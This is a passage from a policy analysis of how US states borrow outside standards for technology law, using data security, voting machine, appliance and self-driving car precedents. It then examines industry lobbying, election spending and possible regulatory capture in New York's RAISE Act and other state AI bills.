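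In 2007 Minnesota became the first state to copy part of the payment card industry's (PCI) security standard into a statute. Merchants there may not keep a card's security code, PIN or full magnetic stripe data after a purchase is approved. If they do and hackers get in, they must repay banks for costs such as replacing cards. Two years later Nevada required businesses that accept cards to comply with the current version of the whole standard, as InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) explained. A business that complies there does not owe damages for a breach unless it was grossly negligent or acted deliberately.

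Constant revision of the card industry's standard was one of the biggest problems with Nevada's law, according to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada's Security of Personal Information Law Post Four* (2009). Unlike Ohio's legislators, Nevada's required businesses to comply by the date in the standard itself or the date the council sets, under the text that FindLaw publishes. This avoids a mismatch with the card industry's timetable, but it also lets a private council decide both what the law requires and when. Merchants had little reason to challenge the law in court, since their contracts would have imposed the same duty even if it were struck down.

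Nevada is less strict with its own agencies. The section in Justia's *2019 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2019) requires them to follow the current CIS Controls, but only "to the extent practicable".

Minnesota's narrow rule has had the clearest use in court. After hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from Target in 2013, banks sued under the Minnesota statute, and in December 2014 a federal judge refused to dismiss that claim. Target later agreed to pay banks about $39 million. The banks had to show that Target kept data it should have deleted, which is far easier to argue about than whether a whole security program reasonably conformed to a framework.

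### Encryption and lost patient data

The best test of a data security safe harbor concerns a simpler one, the exemption for encrypted data in state breach notification laws. By 2008 most states required companies to notify people whose data they had lost. Many of those laws excused a company from this duty if the data was encrypted, or scrambled so that only someone with a key could read it. Some excused the company even if the thief had also obtained the key.

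Miller and Tucker's *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011) examined whether encryption reduced breaches at 4,325 American hospitals from 2005 to 2008. Data on each hospital's software came from an annual industry survey, and data on breaches came from a list that volunteers compiled from news reports and public records requests. In an average year, 1.9% of the hospitals had a publicized breach.

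After controlling for size, spending and other software, the economists found that hospitals using encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a data breach, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.65 points. But hospitals with more valuable records may both be targeted more often and buy more protection, which could explain the difference.

To get around that, Miller and Tucker used the differences between state laws. Where the law excused all encrypted data, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the law to 52% afterward. In states whose laws had no blanket exception, it rose from 50% to 54%. The exception led some hospitals to install encryption for a reason unrelated to how risky their data was. Using only the increase in encryption caused by the exception, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the chance of a publicized breach by 1.5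 percentage points, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9.

The extra breaches came from lost equipment and from fraud by insiders. In one case, a thief stole a laptop holding 28,400 patients' records from a nurse's car. The data was encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer. Miller and Tucker suggested that staff may grow careless when they believe their data is safe, and that hospitals may neglect controls on who can see it. They had no data to test either explanation.

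Two checks support the result. In states that exempted hospitals from the notification law, the encryption exception brought no extra rise in the use of encryption, which is what one would expect if the exception caused the rise in other states. The result also held when the economists removed 39 cases in which official state databases had made the breach public.

The study does not establish that encryption harms patients. It measures the number of publicized breaches, so a lost laptop that nobody can read counts the same as one that leads to identity theft. The survey also asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how widely. The evidence about the law is stronger. Hospitals adopted encryption in response to a legal reward, and there was no sign that publicized breaches fell.

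Ohio's act avoids the narrowest version of this mistake because a company needs administrative, technical and physical safeguards and must follow its own program. That is close to what Miller and Tucker recommended, but nobody has tested the broader approach in a comparable way. The evidence for simply requiring disclosure is a little better. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti estimated in 2011 that notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%.

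### Voting machines and the twenty-year-old edition

Federal law leaves the choice of voting machines to states and localities. It also provides for the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which are much more exact than NIST's AI framework, so a laboratory can test a machine against them and fail it.

*Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (Shanton 2023) describes how the federal voting system guidelines are written. A technical committee drafts them with support from NIST, and the public and two advisory boards comment. The commissioners of the US Election Assistance Commission, a small federal agency, then vote on them. Accredited laboratories test each system, and the agency certifies those that conform. Manufacturers must also deposit their software in an approved repository and report malfunctions after certification.

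The guidelines are not binding unless a state adopts them. In *Election Assistance Commission Updates Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*, Draeger counted 11 states and Washington, D.C. that required full federal certification by statute or rule, and 38 states that used some part of the program. Most states had adopted the earlier voluntary standards in whole or in part by 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*.

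A new edition of the voting standards takes years to reach voting machines. The dates below come from U.S. Election Assistance Commission records, including *Certified Voting Systems* (2026).

| Edition | Adopted | First certified system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 13, 2005 | February 6, 2009 | 3 years, 2 months |
| 1.1 | March 31, 2015 | None on the list | – |
| 2.0 | February 10, 2021 | July 7, 2025 | 4 years, 5 months |

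The government caused some of the delay. The certification program only took full effect in 2007, and no laboratory was accredited to test for version 2.0 until November 2022, 21 months after the commissioners adopted it.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* list had 88 systems in January 2026. Of those, 81 met the 2005 text, five met the 2002 text, and two met version 2.0. By October, the list had four systems that met version 2.0. The commission certified one system under the 2005 text in November 2025, about twenty years after adopting that text. It had stopped taking new systems under the old editions two years earlier, but it still certifies limited changes to existing ones.

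Election offices keep their equipment for years, and federal certification is only one step toward replacing it. Hart InterCivic (2025), which makes the first system certified to version 2.0 of the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG), listed state testing, funding, purchasing and staff training as remaining steps. ES&S reports in its *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that every system its customers now use is certified to version 1.0. ES&S first submitted a system for version 2.0 certification in December 2025.

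The commission did not withdraw existing certificates when it adopted version 2.0. Officials may still use and buy older systems unless state law forbids it, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). That choice kept many state laws workable. A state that required certification to the latest version could not have bought a qualifying machine for more than four years. The AI laws that refer to the "latest version" of a framework avoid this problem only because NIST's framework does not include a test that products must pass.

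### A standards body without members

Revising the voting guidelines requires three commissioners' votes, and the commission has repeatedly lacked them. It had no quorum from December 2010 to January 2015. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines* page, the commission had released a draft of version 1.1 for comment in the summer of 2009, and it adopted that version within three months of regaining a quorum. It then expected to adopt version 2.0 in the first half of 2018, but it lost its quorum again that March for eleven months and adopted the text in 2021.

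The third gap began on July 9, 2026, when the White House removed the last three commissioners. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026), staff can continue work the commissioners had already delegated to them but cannot adopt new or changed guidelines. In September, staff approved the first open-source voting machine, made by VotingWorks. Barbara Simons, a member of the commission's board of advisors, said "we're frozen in time until we have commissioners" (Stella, *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*, 2026). Version 2.1 is under review and cannot take effect until the president nominates and the Senate confirms enough commissioners.

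A state whose law depends on a federal document runs two risks. The administration can order changes to the text, as it did with NIST's AI framework, or nobody may have the authority to change it, as with the voting guidelines.

Nobody has measured how the guidelines affected elections. The share of ballots with no countable vote for president fell from about 1.9% in 2000 to 1.1% in 2004, according to the political scientist Charles Stewart. But that drop followed the replacement of punch-card machines, much of it paid for with federal money, and came before any machine met the 2005 version of the guidelines.

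### Refrigerators and the bargain of 1987

Appliance standards were precise from the beginning. In 1974 the California legislature created the California Energy Commission and let it set minimum efficiency levels for appliances. The commission's first limits, for refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners, took effect later in the decade. Each was a number that a manufacturer could check in a laboratory, such as the most electricity a refrigerator of a given size could use in a year. A model that missed the limit could not be sold in the state.

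Congress told the Department of Energy in 1978 to set national efficiency standards for appliances. Under President Reagan, the department decided almost none were justified. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, and a federal appeals court rejected the department's decision in 1985. By then New York, Florida, Massachusetts and other states had begun passing standards of their own.

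Manufacturers now faced a growing number of state limits and a federal rule of unknown strictness. Their trade associations negotiated a joint bill with NRDC and its allies. Reagan refused to sign it in 1986, then signed a very similar one, the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act, in March 1987.

Manufacturers got a single national limit for each type of product, several years' notice of changes, and an end to most state standards for the products the law covered. Environmental groups and the states got limits that applied everywhere, including in states that would never have passed their own. Congress wrote the first limits into the statute, so a reluctant department could not avoid them. It also required the department to review them on a schedule and barred it from weakening any standard.

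The results of refrigerator standards were easy to track because the industry tested every model in a similar way. An average new refrigerator used about 1,700 kilowatt-hours a year in the early 1970s, under 1,000 by 1987, and about 500 after a stricter federal limit took effect in 2001, even though refrigerators had become larger. Standards were not the only cause, because electricity prices rose sharply in the 1970s and manufacturers found better insulation and compressors. Laboratory figures can also differ from what a refrigerator uses in a hot kitchen. Even so, this evidence is far better than what exists for any of the data security laws.

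The bargain hurt states when the department fell behind, because the ban on weakening a standard did not stop the department from leaving it unchanged. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department had missed all 34 deadlines that had come due. It cited an estimate that delays on just four types of product would cost at least $28 billion in lost energy savings by 2030.

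A state could ask for an exemption if it had an unusual and compelling need. California asked for one in 2005 so it could limit how much water washing machines used. The department refused, and in 2009 an appeals court found its reasons inadequate.

States kept the power to regulate products that federal law did not cover. California set limits for external power supplies, the small adapters that charge phones and laptops, and Congress adopted a national limit for them in 2007.

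### A vocabulary for self-driving cars

SAE International, a society of engineers, published J3016, a set of terms for automated driving, in 2014. It divides vehicles into six levels by how the driving is split between the person and the car.

| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The person, with at most help with either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls speed, but the person must watch the road |
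| 3 | The car, in some conditions; the person must take over on request |
| 4 | The car, in some conditions, with no person needed as backup |
| 5 | The car, wherever a person could drive |

SAE's engineers stated that the levels describe features and do not set requirements. A higher level doesn't mean a safer car. The level depends on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, so two cars that behave alike on the same street can have different levels.

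Legislators and officials who needed definitions for self-driving cars could use SAE's. Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011 using its own definitions, then rewrote it in 2017 to use the SAE levels. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) applied its 2018 rules on driverless cars to levels 3, 4 and 5 and cited the September 2016 edition of J3016. SAE published a new edition two months after those rules took effect. The reference to the old edition did little harm because the changes were mostly clarifications and J3016 contained no safety requirements that could become outdated.

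The trouble came from using the levels as a legal boundary. Tesla told the California DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" feature was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it. Tesla therefore needed no permit to test the feature on public roads and did not have to file the reports that other companies filed. A rival testing a Level 4 car with a trained safety driver needed a permit, although both cars had a person ready to take the wheel. New York City's hiring law gives employers similar room to decide that the rules don't cover them.

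California's officials had to look beyond SAE's levels for safety requirements. They required insurance or a bond of $5 million, a communication link to any car without a driver, and a plan for dealing with the police. For the driving itself, the manufacturer had to certify that it had tested the car and judged it safe for the conditions. SAE's levels determined which manufacturers needed this certification but included no way to check whether it was accurate.

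The automation levels worked better for collecting data. California required companies to report how often a safety driver took over, but this proved a poor measure because companies chose their own routes and decided what to count. In 2021 the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above. A reporting rule mainly has to define who must report, and the levels were well suited to that. The computing threshold in the state frontier AI laws similarly identifies which developers must publish a framework, without ranking how dangerous their models are.

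### Old editions, thin evidence and federal takeovers

The cited editions became outdated in different ways. California's driving rules named a single edition, while the voting guidelines stayed at the 2005 text in practice because new machines took years and the commission kept losing its members. Ohio's legislators tried to prevent this with a one-year deadline, but that put some companies on a different schedule from the one set by the organization that wrote the standard. Nevada uses that organization's transition dates, which suits an industry standard better. For AI, a state agency could set each date after checking that companies can meet the new text, which would also keep the decision with a public body.

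Safe harbors have the weakest record of the tools that states tried. Hospitals responded to the exception for encrypted data, so legal rewards change what companies buy, but no study has found that this kind of reward reduced the harm the law was meant to prevent. Ohio's broader defense remains untested after eight years. Appliance limits produced better evidence because the law specified the quantity that mattered. A state AI law that offered a defense for following a framework could produce similar evidence only if it also required companies to report something countable, such as selection rates or missed crisis referrals.

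State activity does not reliably lead to a federal law. By 2018 every state had passed a breach notification law, but Congress had debated a national one for more than a decade without passing it. In 2017 the House passed a bill to displace state rules on self-driving car design, but it died in the Senate. The appliance deal succeeded because each side had something the other needed. State limits kept products off the shelves, and a court had just reopened the question of federal standards.

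States with AI laws have less to bargain with, because a company that can meet three similar frontier laws by publishing one document has no strong reason to accept strict federal limits in exchange for uniform rules. The 1987 bargain suggests that states would get more from Congress if they first passed a few numerical requirements that companies found hard to ignore.

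## Industry influence on AI requirements

Companies can shape the technical content of an AI law however that content is produced, by sitting on a committee, commenting on a draft, hiring the auditor or writing the text themselves. Legislators need some of this help because a rule that engineers can't apply doesn't protect anyone. Critics call harmful influence "capture", but many people use the word for any result a company likes.

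### Telling capture from expertise and argument

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by getting the state to keep out new competitors. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss defined capture more exactly in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), as an industry consistently or repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own intent and action. They call capture strong if the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak if the regulation still helps the public but less than it would have without the industry's interference.

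Two ordinary parts of lawmaking can look like regulatory capture to outsiders. Companies sometimes supply knowledge that nobody else has, such as why a proposed test gives meaningless results on a developer's newest model. They also sometimes persuade officials in open debate. If a vendor shows in a public comment that others could cheat on an audit formula for hiring tools, and officials fix it, job applicants benefit too.

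Four questions help to separate these cases from capture:

- Did the text change after companies contacted the people writing it?
- Did the change favor the companies?
- Did other interests have equal access when the text changed?
- Is the new text worse for the public than the old one?

Researchers can answer the first three questions from drafts, lobbying records and officials' calendars. The fourth requires a judgment about what the public needs, and experts disagree about that. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked specialists what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. A "yes" to one question is also not enough to show regulatory capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without that group having captured the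 regulator.

### The RAISE Act before the vote

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is a good case for these questions because its drafts can be compared line by line. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, a former Palantir employee with a master's degree in machine learning. Bores gave the largest AI companies one draft in the fall of 2024 and another that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Some of the companies replied in detail. Bores said that California venture capital groups chose not to suggest edits and later paid for a campaign against the bill.

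The bill Gounardes introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required an independent audit every year and protected whistleblowers. It also required each developer to write its safety protocol specifically enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. A first violation could cost up to 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, which would be $50 million for a company that had spent $1 billion.

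The sponsors amended the bill on June 3 and June 9, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, and the New York State Senate passed it on June 12. By then the bill no longer included the audits, the whistleblower clause or the "readily ascertain" requirement, and the maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million. Bores's office explained that state labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). MultiState doesn't say why the audits were removed or who asked for their removal.

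Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that two industry groups, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, still opposed the bill that passed. After failing to stop it, they lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul.

### The governor's rewrite

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and use that time to negotiate "chapter amendments". She signs the bill as passed, and in return legislators promise to amend it the following year. The public has no right to see drafts of the amendments.

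In the second week of December, Hochul sent the sponsors a draft that replaced their entire text with language taken almost word for word from California's SB 53, people who had seen it told journalists. After the two sides reached a deal, Hochul signed the June bill on December 19 and the amendments, S. 8828, on March 27, 2026.

| | Passed June 2025 | Governor's draft, December 2025 | Signed March 2026 |
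|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the governor's draft |
| Unsafe models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or injury | Same as the governor's draft |
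| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Size of the disaster the law covers | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50, or more than $1 billion | Same as the governor's draft |

The final act also dropped two less visible duties. The June bill required developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, while the final act requires them to describe their safeguards and follow the description. The June bill also required them to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

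The sponsors won back some provisions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline, the duty to describe safety plans in detail, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services, with broader authority than California's agency.

The shorter deadline matters less than it seems, because the final act also changed what developers have to report. The San Francisco Public Press found that New York made this change by copying only 12 lines from California's law. New York's June bill had covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave evidence of increased risk. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in that fell outside SB 53.

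### Who asked for the changes

Hochul explained in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point, because the June bill didn't define an "unreasonable" risk, and a company could have faced a $10 million penalty for misjudging it. The final act removed the duty that depended on the term instead of defining it, although the legislature could have let the new office write a definition.

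Industry had asked for something very close to what the governor proposed. A representative of the trade group Tech:NYC told The New York Times that the group wanted the act to look more like California's, Dayen reported in The American Prospect that December. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul's reelection. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills, according to Transformer.

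Supporters of the bill raised money for the governor too. In October, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her nearly $250,000, and the guests included AI experts and software engineers. The Public Press found that supporters had also sent 73 of the 79 letters legislators received about the bill.

Gounardes told the Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations and that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach. He said he was happy with the compromise but did not consider it final. Bores argued that the deal proved California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". When the governor's draft appeared, Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quoted an anonymous source who feared that a law meant as a floor was becoming the ceiling.

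### Was it capture?

The text changed after companies lobbied the governor, and most of the changes favored them. But the final act also covers smaller disasters than the June bill did, and it requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

Anyone could write to a legislator about the June bill, but in December only the governor, the sponsors and the people they chose to consult could affect the text. Both camps, not just the companies, had reached the governor through fundraisers. A tenants' group or a union local without wealthy donors had no comparable access, and it had no draft to object to until the leak.

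The final act is worse at preventing harm than the earlier version because it has no release ban and officials will learn of fewer near misses. But New York gained a regulator with its own income, and companies avoided having to follow two quite different laws. MultiState's analysts thought both versions covered the most advanced developers, although Transformer pointed out that a revenue test could miss a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence.

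This looks more like weak capture than like expertise or open argument. The governor's draft contained no technical knowledge that the sponsors lacked, and the public never heard the argument for it. But capture isn't proven, because Hochul could have wanted a uniform law for her own reasons. President Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, and it is harder to accuse two large states of creating a patchwork when their laws have the same text.

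Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires a repeated pattern, which a single law can't show, but California adds to the evidence. In the weeks before SB 53 passed, California legislators made the same change to the definition of an incident, cut the fines and dropped the audits. The Public Press asked Senator Scott Wiener for records of his contacts with the industry and got no reply. Legislative officials declined to release their records, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. Lobbyists who win an edit in one state can ask the next state to copy it for the sake of uniformity.

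The Public Press disclosed that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism paid for its reporting, and its articles openly criticize the industry. Readers can easily confirm its main claims about the bills' text, but its account of motives is harder to check.

### Lobbying in the state capitals

Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying California state officials in 2025, more than in any year since it started lobbying there in 2010, according to CalMatters' *Big tech spends big in California*. Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying related to technology funding and generative AI. Google had spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. OpenAI spent about $155,000 in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than $200,000.

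TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy, according to *Tech giants are spending*, a CalMatters story. Meta spent about 23 times as much. The comparison is rough, because Meta also lobbies on children's safety, privacy and other matters.

In New York, Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Far more money still goes to Washington, where lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), or about ten times its California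 total for all of 2025.

These totals measure effort, not results. The American Innovators Network's known spending in New York was small compared with them. The group failed to persuade a legislature of more than 200 members, but its side did much better once a single official could reopen the text.

### Election money and the Bores race

Technology investors and executives also formed super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, raised more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. One of its committees released an ad attacking him over the RAISE Act the same week the governor sent her rewrite.

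A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favor AI safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes The Intercept's analysis of federal records, which found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42%, supporting or opposing Bores. Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher in June, said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Several candidates were running, and nobody knows how many votes the ads changed.

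The networks were more cautious in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on those races by October 26 and still had $34 million in cash. The Intercept found that the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. One watchdog group alleges that this practice breaks federal disclosure rules.

The AI industry did poorly in the November elections. Its super PACs lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side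 of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes part of the result to voters' anger about data centers.

Super PACs can influence legislators without winning elections. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that it could draw millions of dollars in hostile ads if she later runs for Congress. No study has measured whether this makes legislators more cautious. The Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for an audit requirement in May 2026, after months of ads against Bores, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported that bill, so its sponsors had less reason to fear such ads.

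### What interviews and public comments add

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, before any state had passed a law on frontier models. The experts came from government, universities, research groups, foundations and think tanks, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

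| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda: deciding which problems policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status: policymakers' respect for people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy at that point. They worried more about weak rules or none than about the danger Stigler described, that large companies would seek strict rules to shut out rivals. The RAISE Act's history fits the concern about weak rules. The study is small and focuses on federal policy, and the list could have prompted some answers. Still, it suggests that lobbying records miss much of industry's influence, because a company that persuades legislators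 to think only about catastrophic weapons does not need to lobby against a rule on hiring.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms and described the situation as an emergency. The most common categories were shaping public debate and evading existing law. They counted attempts and methods, so the total can't establish how often a company got a rule that was worse for the public.

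Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. These results count against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material through public comments.

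This doesn't mean companies have less influence there. Earlier work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, which the study reviews, found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. If both findings hold for AI, companies get results without supplying more evidence. Tran and colleagues could not observe private meetings, and they studied federal agencies, whose comment procedures are more formal than any a governor has to follow.

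### Advocates, accountants and divided companies

People outside AI companies also stand to gain from influencing AI rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies whose incomes AI threatens. It adds that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out.

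In California, outside organizations can formally "sponsor" a bill, which usually means they propose it, help write it and organize its supporters. Fathom, which had hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored SB 813. The bill's supporters in 2026 included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm that funds work on technology policy.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded two smaller changes to SB 813 that summer. In a published letter, the AI safety group Encode asked that the governor not appoint all the members of the proposed commission, and explained why. The bill's author agreed to let the legislature's leaders fill two of the seats. In the same round, the seat for the president of the state accountancy board became a seat for a practicing accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession". The committee attributed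 this change to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. Accountants hope to sell AI audits, and the change would have given their profession a vote on the standards for those audits if the commission had survived.

Technology companies also disagree with each other. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of SB 813, which did not require any company to get an audit. Brockman helped fund Leading the Future while his company, OpenAI, endorsed the Illinois bill.

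Anthropic said the Illinois law would turn practices that leading laboratories already followed into a baseline. That helps explain its support, because a company that already complies spends little to meet the law, while its rivals may have to spend more. This motive fits Stigler's theory of regulation, but the law does little to keep out start-ups because its main duties fall only on large developers. On the fourth question, the public is better off with the audits, whatever the companies' reasons for wanting them.

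### Remedies

Reformers usually propose balanced committees first. Who sits on a committee clearly matters. Four home builders on one committee helped to slow America's model energy code for years, and companies had four members for every civil society member on Europe's AI standards committee. Colorado's balanced working group got nearly all of its draft enacted, but that draft dropped the duty of care. Balance therefore helps a text pass, but there is little evidence that it makes the text stronger.

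Publishing drafts and comments takes little effort and would have helped most in New York. A legislature could require the governor to publish proposed chapter amendments when she sends them to the sponsors, along with a list of the outside groups her staff met about the bill. This openness would provide the evidence needed to tell whether a company won a change by arguing for it in public or received it as a favor. It wouldn't stop companies from getting the rules they want. California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions in a public process. Gregory Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

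Public money can help cover the cost of taking part. California's Public Utilities Commission has long paid consumer groups for their lawyers and experts when they contribute substantially to a decision, and utility customers bear the cost. This lets groups such as The Utility Reform Network employ specialists who work on case after case. The program shows that the idea is practical, but its effect on decisions has not been clearly measured. For AI, a state could add the cost to the fees that large developers pay, as New York does to fund its regulator. Officials would need a clear rule on who qualifies, or the money would go to groups that agree with them.

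The evidence for giving the state its own testing capacity is better, although it comes from other fields. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, also cited by Tran and colleagues, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If only the developers can test their models, only they can supply such data. In the Gujarat pollution audits, auditors reported more truthfully when researchers paid them and rechecked their readings. No state yet has the access to frontier models that it would need to do its own testing.

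Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a rule. Texas has set them for most of its agencies since 1977, and a commission reviews each agency before its date. The reviews have led legislators to abolish or merge dozens of agencies. But expiry dates also help a rule's opponents, because the rule ends if legislators do nothing. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because legislators did not renew it. If an AI safety duty had an expiry date, its opponents could end it the same way, by blocking renewal.

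Expiration dates make more sense on provisions that protect companies, such as the Texas framework defense or the exemption of reports from public records laws. If those provisions lapsed after five years, companies that wanted to keep them would have to show legislators what the public had gained in return.
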